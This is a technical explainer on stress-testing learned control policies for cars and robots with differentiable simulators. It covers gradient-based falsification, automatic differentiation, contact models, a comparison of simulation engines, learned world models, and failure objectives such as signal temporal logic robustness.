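# Stress-testing and analyzing learned policies with differentiable simulators

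## How a gradient passes through a simulated run

A differentiable simulator is a program that imitates a physical system, such as cars in traffic or a robot arm. It can also compute derivatives, which measure how much a slight change in each input to a simulated run would change the outcome. Engineers can use these derivatives to improve a controller, and testers can use them to search for conditions under which it fails.

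Learned controllers are usually neural networks, and nobody can tell from a large network's weights what it will do when a truck cuts in. Formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every possible input, has worked for small networks, but *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) considers networks with millions of parameters generally too large for it. The remaining option is to run the controller repeatedly in a simulator and look for failures.

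### Policies, rollouts and failures

The policy under test is a learned function that maps observations to actions. A rollout is one simulated run of the policy over a fixed number of time steps. In each step, the simulator produces an observation, such as a camera image or a list of distances, the policy maps it to an action, and the simulator computes the next state of the world. The next step starts from that state, so an early action affects every later observation.

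Scenario parameters are the quantities the tester can vary, such as other cars' actions, wind, friction and the positions of objects. In *RADIUM*, a framework for finding and repairing robot failures, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) used 4 scenario parameters for a robot that grasps an object but 1,280 for a group of drones flying through uncertain wind.

To search for failures, a tester also needs a failure objective, a number computed from a rollout that measures how close the policy came to failing. A yes-or-no result would not be enough, because it would give a near miss and an uneventful drive the same score. For collisions, Corso and colleagues' survey names the miss distance (the separation at the point of closest approach) as a common choice. A low number means danger in the survey, whereas a high number does in *RADIUM*.

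Testers search for a policy's failures, rather than letting it drive and recording what goes wrong, because good policies seldom fail. The robotaxi operator Waymo reports about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% (55) fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than its human benchmark. These figures imply only about three such crashes, or roughly one per 90 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Recorded driving is also a poor source of such cases because safety-critical scenarios are infrequent in the logs, as *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) points out.

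Even in a simulator, trying scenarios at random can be inefficient or even intractable if failures are rare, Corso and colleagues warn. A rollout of the highway-driving task in *RADIUM* takes 0.70 seconds. If one random scenario in a million ended in a crash, finding each crash would take about eight days of computing on average. Parallel machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computing time.

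### Searching with and without derivatives

Testers search for scenario parameters that make the policy fail, a task called falsification. Most methods use black-box search, which relies only on the outcomes of rollouts, not their derivatives.

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) starts from a recorded traffic scene and changes how another vehicle accelerates and how its path curves. It recomputes the laser-scanner readings that the self-driving car would receive, runs the complete driving software on them, and scores the resulting plan for collisions, broken traffic rules and discomfort. A search algorithm uses the scores so far to pick the next change. Wang and colleagues generated more than 4,000 adversarial scenarios this way for a range of driving systems, without needing any knowledge of the systems' internals.

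Black-box search is still used because of that generality. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to tune a generator of starting scenes, based on a score that measures how safety-critical each scene became in simulation. The score is not differentiable, but reinforcement learning does not need it to be.

The drawback is that each rollout returns only one number, however many parameters the tester varied. If the score gets worse after a change to 1,280 wind parameters, the tester can't tell which of them mattered. A gradient provides one number per parameter. The search can then adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that brings failure closer, run a new rollout, and repeat.

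Gradients are local, though. They describe what small changes do near the current scenario, and Dawson and colleagues observe that plain gradient searches typically end with a single failure, which may be only the worst one in its neighborhood. Black-box methods run less risk of getting stuck like this, at the price of more computation and poor scaling to many parameters. (All of this assumes that the gradient is right, which is not always so.)

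### A car that follows another

A small example shows where the derivatives come from. A car under test follows another car. Two numbers describe the situation: the gap between the cars in meters, and the closing speed, which is the rate at which the gap shrinks in meters per second. The gap starts at 10 m and the closing speed at 0, and each time step lasts one second.

The scenario parameters are b₀ and b₁, how hard the lead car brakes in the first and second steps, in m/s². The policy observes the closing speed and brakes at k times that value, with k = 0.5. The simulator then has two rules:

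next gap = gap − closing speed

next closing speed = closing speed + lead braking − policy braking

If the lead car brakes at 4 and then at 2, the rollout goes as follows.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Lead braking (m/s²) | Policy braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | no effect on the final gap | no effect on the final gap |
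| 3 | 2 | | | |

The run ends with 2 m to spare. Take the final gap as the failure objective, with a collision at zero. The example is simple enough to write that gap as a formula. The closing speed is b₀ after one step and (1 − k)·b₀ + b₁ after two, and the gap loses both amounts:

final gap = 10 − (2 − k)·b₀ − b₁

Its derivatives at this rollout are −1.5 with respect to b₀, −1 with respect to b₁, and +4 with respect to k. An extra 1 m/s² of braking by the lead car shrinks the gap by 1.5 m if applied during the first second and by 1 m if applied during the next. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 0.4 m to the gap. A tester can use the derivatives for b₀ and b₁ to search for a crash, and an engineer can use the one for k to repair the policy.

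### The chain rule, forwards and backwards

Automatic differentiation computes the gradient without a formula for it, which no one can write down for a simulator with a road map, a camera and a neural network in it. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that any numerical program consists of elementary operations, such as additions, products and sines, whose derivatives are known. The method applies the chain rule to these operations one at a time while the program runs. It works with numbers at every step, so it doesn't build up a huge algebraic expression.

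Forward mode computes derivatives as the simulation runs. For b₀, one extra unit of lead braking in the first step raises the closing speed at 1 s by one unit. The policy reacts by braking 0.5 harder, so the closing speed at 2 s rises by only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gap is 1 m smaller at 2 s and 1.5 m smaller at 3 s, so the derivative is −1.5, as before. This pass covers only b₀, so b₁ and k each need their own.

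Reverse mode first runs the whole rollout and stores the intermediate values. Then it works backwards from the result, and computes for each quantity the derivative of the final gap with respect to that quantity:

- The closing speed at 2 s comes straight off the final gap, so its derivative is −1. Since b₁ adds directly to that closing speed, −1 is also the derivative for b₁.
- The policy's braking at 1 s subtracts from the same closing speed, so its derivative is +1. That braking was k times a closing speed of 4, which makes the derivative for k equal to +4. (In the first step the closing speed was 0, so k had no influence there.)
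- The closing speed at 1 s shrinks the next gap (−1), carries over into the next closing speed (−1) and makes the policy brake (+0.5). The sum is −1.5, and because b₀ adds directly to this closing speed, −1.5 is the derivative for b₀.

One backward pass produced all three derivatives. One pass would also be enough for a policy network with a hundred thousand weights, because each weight's derivative follows from quantities that the pass computes anyway.

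Over many time steps, the chain rule becomes a long product of matrices, one per step, each holding the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. The order of multiplication does not affect the answer, but it greatly affects the amount of computation. Reverse mode starts from the outcome, which is a single number, so the running product stays a single row, whereas starting from the inputs gives it one column for every parameter. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) therefore recommends reverse mode when a function has more inputs than outputs. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients for training neural networks, is reverse mode applied to the training error.

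Baydin and colleagues report that computing a full gradient in reverse mode takes less than six times as many operations as the original program, and typically two to three times as many, regardless of the number of inputs. They also timed three methods on a thermodynamic formula with 50 inputs. Finite differences, which change one input at a time and rerun the program, took 28.6 times as long as the formula itself. Forward mode took 7.7 times as long, and reverse mode about twice as long. The ratios will differ between programs, but the gap widened steadily as they added inputs. Finite differences are also less accurate, because a large change in an input introduces error from the function's curvature and a very small one makes rounding error dominate.

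For simulated robots, reverse-mode differentiation is much faster than finite differences. Dawson and colleagues tested it on a highway task with a policy of about 64,000 parameters. A rollout took 1.72 seconds with reverse-mode differentiation and 0.70 seconds without it. Finite differences would need about 64,000 extra rollouts, which would take more than twelve hours. The overhead was larger on their drone tasks, which also have a camera in the loop, at four to five times the plain rollout time.

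Reverse mode needs the intermediate values of the entire rollout, so its memory use grows with the length of the computation. The backward pass above, for example, needed the closing speed of 4 from the middle of the run. Forward mode uses constant memory, according to *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018), which makes it a sensible choice for a long rollout with only a few scenario parameters.

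Automatic differentiation computes the derivative to machine precision, but only for the operations the program executed. If the code contains a branch (brake if the obstacle is closer than 5 m, otherwise do nothing), the derivative reflects only the branch that ran.

### Direct and indirect paths

The −1.5 that the backward pass gave for the first braking is the sum of two parts. If the policy's braking were frozen at its recorded values, an extra unit of lead braking would shrink the gap by 2 m, one in each of the two following seconds. This −2 comes from the direct path, by which a scenario change affects the outcome through the dynamics alone, with the tested policy's actions held fixed. The remaining +0.5 comes from the indirect path, which runs through what the policy observes and how it reacts. Here the policy observes a higher closing speed and brakes harder, which restores half a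 meter of the gap. For b₁ the indirect part is zero, since the run ends before any reaction to the second braking can change the gap.

The terms come from Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, a method that searches for dangerous traffic using the direct path only. Both paths are visible in the general rollout gradient, which Dawson and colleagues write out. Let xₜ be the state at time t, R the function that renders an observation o from it, π the policy, u its action, f the simulator's rule for the next state, and φ the scenario parameters. Write Sₜ for the derivative of xₜ with respect to φ, with S₀ = 0 if the scenario parameters leave the starting state alone. Then

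Sₜ₊₁ = ∂f/∂φ + (∂f/∂x)·Sₜ + (∂f/∂u)·(∂π/∂o)·(∂R/∂x)·Sₜ

Here ∂f/∂φ is the effect of the scenario parameters within the current step, and (∂f/∂x)·Sₜ carries the effects of earlier steps forward through the physics. The long product carries them through the observation, the policy and the action. Scenario parameters that directly alter the image, such as the lighting, add another term, (∂f/∂u)·(∂π/∂o)·(∂R/∂φ). The gradient of the failure objective is the sum, over all steps, of the derivative of the objective with respect to xₜ times Sₜ.

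The direct path is the part of the gradient that remains after deleting every product that contains ∂π/∂o. The deleted products make up the indirect path, which includes the later physical consequences of the policy's reactions. Computing only the direct path has the large practical advantage of not requiring a differentiable policy or renderer.

In the car example, a search loses very little by following only the direct path. The tester wants to reduce the final gap from 2 m to 0. Along the full gradient, b₀ and b₁ grow in the ratio 1.5 to 1, and the collision comes at about b = (4.92, 2.62). Along the direct path, they grow in the ratio 2 to 1, and the collision comes at (5, 2.5). The straight-line distance from the starting point (4, 2) to the collision is less than 1% longer along the direct path. The policy still reacts during the rollout in both cases, but the direct path leaves those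 reactions out of the derivative.

The direct path gives a less accurate measurement. Its derivatives already predict a collision at (4.8, 2.4), where the actual rollout ends with 0.4 m to spare. It overstates the danger of the first braking by a third because it leaves out the policy's reaction.

The search can also fail when the policy reacts more strongly. With k = 2.5, the follower brakes very hard and the derivative for b₀ changes sign, so each extra unit of braking by the lead car in the first second now increases the final gap by 0.5 m. The direct path still gives −2. A step that follows only the direct path raises b₀ by two units for every unit of b₁, so the two effects cancel exactly and the final gap stays at 10 m however far the search goes. Similarly, Hanselmann and colleagues hypothesize that the indirect path becomes more important as driving policies become harder to attack.

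## Choosing a simulator: what can be differentiated and at what cost

The car-following example consisted of two rules, with no steering, no tires and nothing to collide with. A simulator can return a derivative only for a quantity in its equations, so a tester who suspects that a policy fails on wet roads needs a simulator that models friction. Adding physics usually makes runs slower, and modeling contact between bodies often makes the gradients worse too. Driving tests can mostly avoid modeling contact because the run can end at the collision, but tests of a walking robot can't, because the robot touches the ground all the time.

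### Driving without forces

Traffic simulators often move cars with the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. The state consists of the rear axle's position (x, y), the heading θ and the speed v. The inputs are the acceleration a and the front wheel's steering angle δ. With wheelbase L and time step h, the model is

next x = x + h·v·cos θ

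next y = y + h·v·sin θ

next θ = θ + h·(v/L)·tan δ

next v = v + h·a

These equations are smooth at any realistic steering angle, and their derivatives are easy to interpret. For example, if a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m is driving straight at 10 m/s, one extra degree of steering during a single 0.1 s step turns it by 0.36 degrees, which moves it 12 cm sideways over the next two seconds.

A kinematic model describes motion without forces. The wheels always roll in the direction they point, so the car can't skid, and there is no friction coefficient to differentiate with respect to. The model is adequate for ordinary city driving but poorly describes a hard swerve on a wet road, which a search for crashes may well propose.

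*Waymax* (Gulino, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is a driving simulator built around recorded traffic. Each run starts from a real scene in Waymo's public motion dataset, with a road map and several seconds of tracked positions for the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Some road users can replay their recorded motion while a policy or a simple driving rule controls others. One available motion model is a bicycle model that takes acceleration and path curvature as inputs. The code uses JAX, Google's library for automatic differentiation on GPUs and similar chips, so gradients can pass through the cars' motion.

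Waymax represents road users as boxes and does not simulate cameras or laser scanners. It can therefore test how a policy plans, but a policy that drives from camera images would also need a renderer, which must be differentiable if the gradient is to include the indirect path. Replayed traffic does not react to the tested car, so if that car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may drive into it.

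Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*, used Waymax to train a driving policy. They compared the simulated trajectory with the recorded one and backpropagated the error through the car's dynamics to the policy's weights. This needs only recorded trajectories, which are much easier to obtain than the pedal and steering inputs behind them. Nachkov and colleagues later used the same simulator for planning in Differentiable Simulation for Search, which simulates a possible future and improves the planned actions by gradient descent before the car executes them. A tester can instead use such gradients to adjust another car's actions to make the outcome worse.

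### Four families of contact model

Simulating robots that walk, grasp or climb requires a contact model, the rule for computing the forces between touching bodies. The contact force is zero until the bodies touch and then takes whatever value keeps them apart. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (Newbury, Collins et al., 2024) identifies this discontinuity as a challenge specific to the contact model. Most engines handle it in one of four ways.

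**Penalty springs.** The simulator puts a stiff spring between overlapping bodies, so the floor pushes back on a wheel in proportion to how far the wheel has sunk into it. The force has a simple formula that is easy to differentiate. But a body at rest must sink to some depth d before the spring carries its weight. Without damping, a simulation that uses semi-implicit Euler, a common time-stepping method, becomes unstable if the time step exceeds 2√(d/g), where g is the acceleration of gravity. The limit is about 20 ms if the tester accepts 1 mm of sinking, and about 2 ms for 0.01 mm. According to the documentation of Newton, a physics engine for GPUs, its semi-implicit solver needs a time step small enough for the stiffness and damping forces.

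**Convex relaxation.** MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine from Google DeepMind, computes all the contact forces in a time step together by solving an optimization problem. The exact laws of contact and friction would make this problem hard to solve, so MuJoCo relaxes them to make it convex, so that a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The relaxed contacts are slightly soft, and bodies can overlap a little. As with springs, stiffer contacts require smaller time steps, while softer ones are less realistic. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) traces wrong gradients in penalty-based simulators to the same stiffness.

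**Complementarity conditions.** These state the contact law exactly:

gap ≥ 0, force ≥ 0, gap × force = 0

The contact force is zero when the bodies are apart and can be positive when they touch. Similarly, a contact sticks while the sideways force stays below the friction coefficient times the normal force, and slides once it reaches that limit. Nimble, an engine from 2021, uses a linear version of these conditions that replaces the round cone of permitted friction forces with a flat-sided pyramid, while Dojo, from 2022, keeps the cone. Neither needs an artificial spring, but the derivative of the solution changes abruptly where contact begins or sliding starts.

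In **position-based dynamics**, the simulator first moves every body as if nothing were in the way. Then it shifts overlapping bodies apart and computes their velocities from the corrected positions. Google's physics library Brax has a version of this method, and so does Newton, under the name XPBD.

The choice of contact model affects which failures a gradient can help find. Suppose a robot's hand passes 1 mm above a cup. With hard contact, the cup has no effect on the rollout, so the derivative does not indicate that lowering the hand by 2 mm would knock the cup over. With a softened contact that acts at a slight distance, the derivative would reflect the cup's presence, but the simulation would include a force that does not exist in reality.

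### Two ways to differentiate a step

A penalty force is computed directly from a formula, whereas complementarity conditions and convex problems need an iterative solver. An engine can differentiate through such a solver in two ways.

Newbury and colleagues found that most differentiable simulators rely on automatic differentiation. Such a simulator can record every operation on a "tape" and run reverse-mode differentiation over the recording. The tape includes every iteration of the contact solver, which adds to the memory a long rollout already needs.

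The alternative is the implicit function theorem, which gives the derivative of a solution from the equation it satisfies. For example, suppose we use Newton's method to compute the square root of φ = 4. Starting from a guess of 3, the method goes through 2.167 and 2.006 on its way to 2, and a tape would store all of these guesses. But the answer x satisfies x² − φ = 0. If φ changes slightly, x must change so that the equation still holds, which requires 2x·dx = dφ. The derivative dx/dφ is therefore 1/(2x) = 0.25, which we can compute from the final answer without storing the guesses.

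For a simulator, let r(xₜ₊₁, xₜ, φ) = 0 be the equations that the next state must satisfy, given the current state and the scenario parameters. The same argument gives

∂xₜ₊₁/∂xₜ = −(∂r/∂xₜ₊₁)⁻¹·(∂r/∂xₜ)

No engine needs to compute that inverse in full. For a failure objective J, it is enough to solve one linear system per step for a vector w:

(∂r/∂xₜ₊₁)ᵀ·w = −∂J/∂xₜ₊₁

Here ∂J/∂xₜ₊₁, which the backward pass has already computed, includes the effect of the next state on all later steps. The adjoint method then computes the step's contribution to the gradient for φ as wᵀ·(∂r/∂φ) and uses the same w to compute the derivatives for the current state and the action.

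The memory needed per step no longer depends on how long the solver ran. The engine still stores the state at every step, so total memory grows with the length of the rollout. Checkpointing reduces that total by storing only some states and recomputing the others during the backward pass, which takes extra computing time. It also works for taped engines.

The theorem applies to an exact solution, so if the solver stops early, the derivative is for a slightly different next state from the one in the rollout. The matrix ∂r/∂xₜ₊₁ must also be invertible, and the equations must be smooth at the solution. The smoothness condition fails at the corners of a contact law.

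### Which engines provide gradients today

An engine known for being differentiable may no longer be, or only part of it may be. For example, MuJoCo XLA (MJX), the version of MuJoCo for GPUs and similar chips, has two implementations. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the one written in JAX "roughly supports gradients" and suits small scenes. For everything else, the developers recommend the one based on NVIDIA's Warp, which handles contacts faster and supports more features but offers no automatic differentiation. According to MuJoCo Warp's separate documentation, the developers are still considering gradient support.

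A tester who wants gradients from MuJoCo therefore has to use the slower implementation. With a single scene, it can be ten times slower than ordinary MuJoCo on a CPU. Running 8,192 copies of a single-humanoid scene on an Nvidia A100, it reached 950,000 steps per second in total, while ordinary MuJoCo reached 1.8 million on a 64-core processor. Its speed also drops faster than ordinary MuJoCo's as the number of bodies grows. For collisions between convex meshes, the developers advise fewer than about 32 vertices per mesh, too few for finely detailed objects.

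Newton's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes Warp as a framework for writing differentiable GPU programs, and Newton as a physics engine built on it, with interchangeable solvers. Programs written in Warp are not automatically differentiable. MuJoCo Warp, for example, provides no gradients through the physics, so neither does Newton's MuJoCo solver, which runs on it. Newton's solver feature table lists gradient support as "basic" for two other solvers, SemiImplicit and Featherstone, which means that several worked examples exist.

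Brax is in a similar position because MJX has succeeded its "generalized" physics pipeline, which is no longer maintained. Nimble and Dojo have more rigorous contact models, but both run on the CPU. *Ostrich* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) describes Dojo as dormant and its support for non-flat contact surfaces as experimental.

### Ostrich: hard contact with large time steps

Kučera and Zimmermann built their own simulator, Ostrich, to combine hard contact, usable gradients and GPU speed. In each time step it solves one system of equations for motion, joints, contact, friction and motors together. For a gap a and a contact force b, the three complementarity conditions become a single equation:

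a + b − √(a² + b²) = 0

The contact equation gap + force − √(gap² + force²) = 0 holds exactly when neither the gap nor the force is negative and at least one of them is zero. A gap of 0 and a force of 3 give 3 − 3 = 0, whereas a gap of 1 and a force of 1 give 0.59, so the solver has to keep iterating. Ostrich evaluates the contact forces at the end of the step rather than the beginning, which keeps large steps stable. The backward pass uses the implicit function theorem and reuses the matrix from the forward solve.

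To compare simulation with reality, Kučera and Zimmermann drove a 106 kg three-wheeled robot over a 14.4 cm high wooden pallet 14 times, at speeds of up to about 2 m/s. They tuned Ostrich, MuJoCo and Newton's SemiImplicit solver on four of the runs, then fed the recorded wheel commands from the other ten into each engine. All three reproduced the climb. Their errors were similar and were largest on runs with a lot of turning, because the robot's turning response varied between runs while every engine used a constant friction coefficient, a mismatch that a better contact solver would not fix.

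The engines differed far more in their usable time step, the largest step that keeps the error within twice its minimum. Each engine ran at or near that limit in the gradient test. The task was to find, within 50 gradient steps, 30 numbers describing the wheel speeds that would make the simulated robot drive past a box the size of the pallet and stop at a target. MJX replaced ordinary MuJoCo in this test because ordinary MuJoCo has no automatic differentiation.

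| | Ostrich | MuJoCo / MJX | Newton SemiImplicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on ten real runs (position and heading combined) | 0.21 m | 0.32 m | 0.27 m |
| Largest usable time step | 100 ms | 2 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Steps in a 6-second rollout | 60 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Problems solved, out of 25 | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Time per gradient step, after setup | 0.55 s | 116 s | 2.6 s |
| Parallel rollouts at peak throughput (24 GB GPU) | 8,192 | 4,096, with checkpointing | 512 |
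| Peak throughput, gradient steps per second | 348 | 12 | 23 |

MJX ran out of memory at 8 parallel rollouts without checkpointing, because it recorded every iteration of its contact solver for differentiation. Ostrich could run 32,768 parallel rollouts with checkpointing, at about half its peak throughput. SemiImplicit's gradients became infinite or undefined in rollouts longer than about 2 seconds. MJX typically approached the target without stopping there.

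Kučera and Zimmermann conclude that none of the six differentiable simulators they surveyed produces clean gradients through stiff box contact. Brax's spring and generalized pipelines gave unusable gradients, and its position-based pipeline could not simulate the robot stably. Newton's XPBD solver switches off part of its velocity calculation during differentiation, so its gradients are only approximate. Genesis gave rigid-body gradients close to zero, although Genesis World's *Differentiable simulation* page advertises backpropagation from a simulated outcome to the inputs. Kučera and Zimmermann report no gradient tests for Dojo, which they set aside because it is dormant and limited to the CPU, or for TinyDiffSim, which supports only simple shapes. Their conclusion is therefore well supported for the GPU engines that most testers would try first, but not for Dojo.

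The comparison also comes from Ostrich's own developers, and its task has no policy in the loop. A policy that acts 50 times a second limits the time step to 20 ms, so Ostrich would need 300 steps for the 6-second rollout. It would then take ten times fewer steps than MJX, rather than fifty times fewer.

Gradients did not save time on a single small problem. Kučera and Zimmermann tried a black-box search that ran 64 Ostrich rollouts at once, and it solved the 30-number task about as quickly as the gradient search. It needed about 1,800 rollouts, against 50 forward and backward passes, but a GPU can run 64 rollouts in parallel in little more time than one. Gradients help more when there are many searches to run or many parameters to vary. With 300 parameters, the black-box search needed twice as many rollouts, while the gradient search needed no more computation than before.

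Ostrich has limits that matter for failure analysis. It does not model bouncing, and its real-world evidence comes from one wheeled robot. Differentiating through the moment when a contact begins or ends remains an open problem, and that is the moment of interest when a robot drops an object. On 10-second drives over rough terrain, the full gradient grew by a factor of about 1.13 per step, or roughly four million over 125 steps, which made it useless for optimization. Kučera and Zimmermann instead held the contact geometry fixed within each step while differentiating. This gave good search directions, and the median trajectory error over 50 terrains was 0.14 m. A tester could use this gradient for search but should not report it as the sensitivity of the outcome, because it omits the effect of changes in contact geometry within each step.

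### Learned world models

Testers can also train a neural network to imitate a physics engine and get gradients from the network instead. Such a network, called a world model, predicts the next state from the current state and action, and is differentiable by construction. Newbury and colleagues exclude world models from their review because they aren't constrained to obey the laws of physics.

Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SuperMimic*, used a world model to train a policy that makes a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, imitate recorded human movements. Their physics engine was MuJoCo Warp, which has no gradients. Training repeats a cycle:

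1. The current policy controls the robot in MuJoCo Warp, and the program stores the resulting states and actions.
2. The world model learns to reproduce stretches of 8 steps from this data.
3. The policy runs inside the world model for 32 steps, about 0.64 seconds of motion. Gradients of the reward flow back through those steps to the policy's weights. A second network estimates the reward that would follow after the last step.

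After 3 hours of training on one GPU, the policy outperformed SONIC, an earlier controller trained for 7 days on 128 GPUs. It failed on 25 of 129,514 movements, while SONIC failed on 179 and a SuperMimic policy trained for 9.8 hours on two GPUs failed on none. The policy also worked on the physical robot, including for a 360-degree flip. The world model ran more than ten times faster than MuJoCo Warp at practical batch sizes, and its prediction error stayed about the same as the training data grew from 1 to 264 hours of movement.

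Liao and colleagues used their world model to train a policy, but a tester could use the same setup. The model takes friction, calibration offsets and the torso's center of mass as inputs, so it can supply derivatives of a fall with respect to each of them. The model lacks other scenario parameters. Its training data contains only flat ground with no objects, and they left out sudden pushes because the deterministic model cannot capture them. To find which pushes would topple the robot or which curbs would trip it, a tester would first have to collect new data and retrain the model.

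A search for failures may also find errors in a learned model instead of failures of the policy, because the model learns from what the policy normally does and the search moves away from that, toward states with little data. Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate derivatives either. In *Trust What Repeats*, Dang and Edelkamp (2026) report that their own version of SuperMimic predicted returns within 0.5% of the simulator's, but for the largest gradients, the actual change in the simulator was only 1% of the predicted change.

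A compromise is to run each rollout in the physics engine and use the learned model only for the backward pass. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier training method, DMO, that does this. If this approach were used for testing, every reported failure would come from the physics engine, so an error in the learned model could misdirect the search but could not add a crash that didn't occur in the physics engine. However, each gradient step would need a new simulator rollout, so the method would lose SuperMimic's speed advantage.

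## Stating failure as a quantity that gradients can act on

The backward pass starts from a failure objective that the tester has to define, whichever simulator runs the rollout. An objective that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise gives no useful gradient. In the car-following example, the cars collide when 1.5·b₀ + b₁ reaches 10. At b = (4, 2) the sum is 8, and raising b₀ to 4.1 only brings it to 8.15, so the objective stays at 0 and its derivative is 0. At the collision boundary the objective jumps and has no derivative. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) makes the same point about any verdict on a trajectory, and replaces the verdict with a smooth likelihood that the trajectory meets its requirement. That likelihood can be too small for a computer to represent at the start of a search, so the method uses its logarithm.

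### Distances, times and rules

Most testers use a physical quantity instead. The miss distance from Corso and colleagues' survey changes smoothly as the cars approach each other, but it ignores speed. A gap of 2 m is normal in a parking lot and alarming on a highway. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, list several proxies for accident risk that take motion into account:

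- Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the example it is 10/4 = 2.5 s after one second and 6/4 = 1.5 s after two.
- Required deceleration is how hard the follower must brake to avoid the crash. If the lead car holds its speed, this is the closing speed squared over twice the gap, which gives 0.8 and then 1.33 m/s².
- Post-encroachment time, which suits intersections, is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another arriving there.

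Time to collision is an awkward objective for a gradient search because it is infinite when the closing speed is zero, as at the start of the example, and its derivative grows without bound as the closing speed approaches zero. Its inverse (closing speed over gap) avoids this but becomes infinite at contact. Required deceleration also becomes infinite at contact, so a search has to stop or cap the value there.

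A low score should also mean that the policy did something wrong. If the search only minimizes distance, it can get a low score by having another car ram the tested one. In a presentation, Toyota Research Institute of North America called "never crash" an insufficient requirement for this reason and asked for formal rules that capture the exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule: the attacking car succeeds only if the other vehicles collide with each other while the attacker stays safe. The search uses reinforcement learning, so the reward for a successful attack can be all-or-nothing.

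### Signal temporal logic

Many requirements concern timing as well as distance. A car may have to restore a safe gap within three seconds of a cut-in, for example. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a small language for writing such requirements as formulas over quantities that vary with time. Each formula has a robustness score, which is positive when the rollout meets the requirement and negative when it violates it. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, give the rules in roughly this form:

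| Formula | Meaning | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| q > c | the quantity q exceeds c now | q − c |
| not A | A does not hold | minus the score of A |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | A holds at every step in a time window | the minimum over the window |
| eventually A | A holds at some step in the window | the maximum over the window |
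| A until B | B holds at some step in the window, and A holds up to then | the maximum over those steps of the smallest score involved |

"Always keep a gap above d" therefore has the score min(gapₜ − d). The gaps in the car example were 10, 10, 6 and 2 m, so the score is 1 for d = 1 m and −1 for d = 3 m. "Eventually reach the goal" has the score max(r − distanceₜ), where r is the radius of the goal region. If r is 0.5 m and a robot's distances from the goal are 4, 2, 0.3 and 1 m, the score is 0.2, because the robot was inside the goal region once. A requirement to do both has the smaller of the two scores. Falsification means minimizing the score until it becomes negative.

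This score can mislead a search when a formula combines quantities of very different sizes. One benchmark in Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues' *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (2026), which covers a yearly competition between falsification tools, requires that if a car's engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four. To violate this, the car has to exceed 35 in those four seconds without the engine reaching 3,000 during the 30. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,200 and the speed at 30. The score is the larger of 200, the engine's excess over 3,000, and 5, the speed's margin below 35, so the gradient ignores the car's speed until the engine's peak falls to 3,005. Dividing each quantity by its typical range reduces the problem.

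Some testers add guidance by hand. The competition tool ATheNA takes a weighted average of the STL score and a score its developers wrote for each benchmark after studying the model. For a requirement on how long a transmission stays in first gear, where the gear is a discrete quantity, they gave the STL score no weight. A handwritten score can speed up a search considerably, but it steers the search toward failures the engineer already expects.

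The minima and maxima also cause problems for gradients. The minimum over 10, 10, 6 and 2 depends only on the 2, so the derivative with respect to each of the other three values is zero. When two moments are almost tied, a small step can change which one is the minimum, and the gradient jumps. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) attributes the widespread use of derivative-free search in falsification partly to this lack of smoothness.

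Testers can still differentiate the exact score, since ties are rare. *STL-based Optimization of Biomolecular Neural Networks for Regression and Control* (2025) does so to avoid smoothing errors. Software for this has existed since *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), which turned STL formulas into computation graphs that automatic differentiation can handle. Kapoor and colleagues' newer library evaluates all time steps in parallel and can also differentiate with respect to the time limits in a formula. A tester could use this to measure how much a slightly later deadline would improve the score.

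### Smoothing the minimum

The usual remedy is to replace the minimum with a soft minimum:

soft minimum = −(1/β)·log Σ exp(−β·gapₜ)

The number β controls how closely the result follows the true minimum. The derivative with respect to each gap is exp(−β·gapₜ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Every moment therefore receives some share of the gradient, and the smallest gap receives the most. For gaps of 10, 10, 6 and 2 m, two values of β give very different results:

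| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft minimum | 1.98 m | −7.4 m |
| Largest possible error for four gaps | 1.4 m | 13.9 m |
| Gradient share of the 2 m gap | 98% | 39% |
| Gradient share of the 6 m gap | 2% | 26% |
| Gradient share of each 10 m gap | 0.03% | 17% |

With β = 0.1, the soft minimum indicates a deep collision in a rollout where the cars never came closer than 2 m. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) proves that the soft minimum of m values lies below the true minimum by at most log(m)/β, and that the error is largest when all the values are equal. The bound grows with the number of time steps. For a rollout of 100 steps, keeping the error below 0.1 m requires a β of at least 46.

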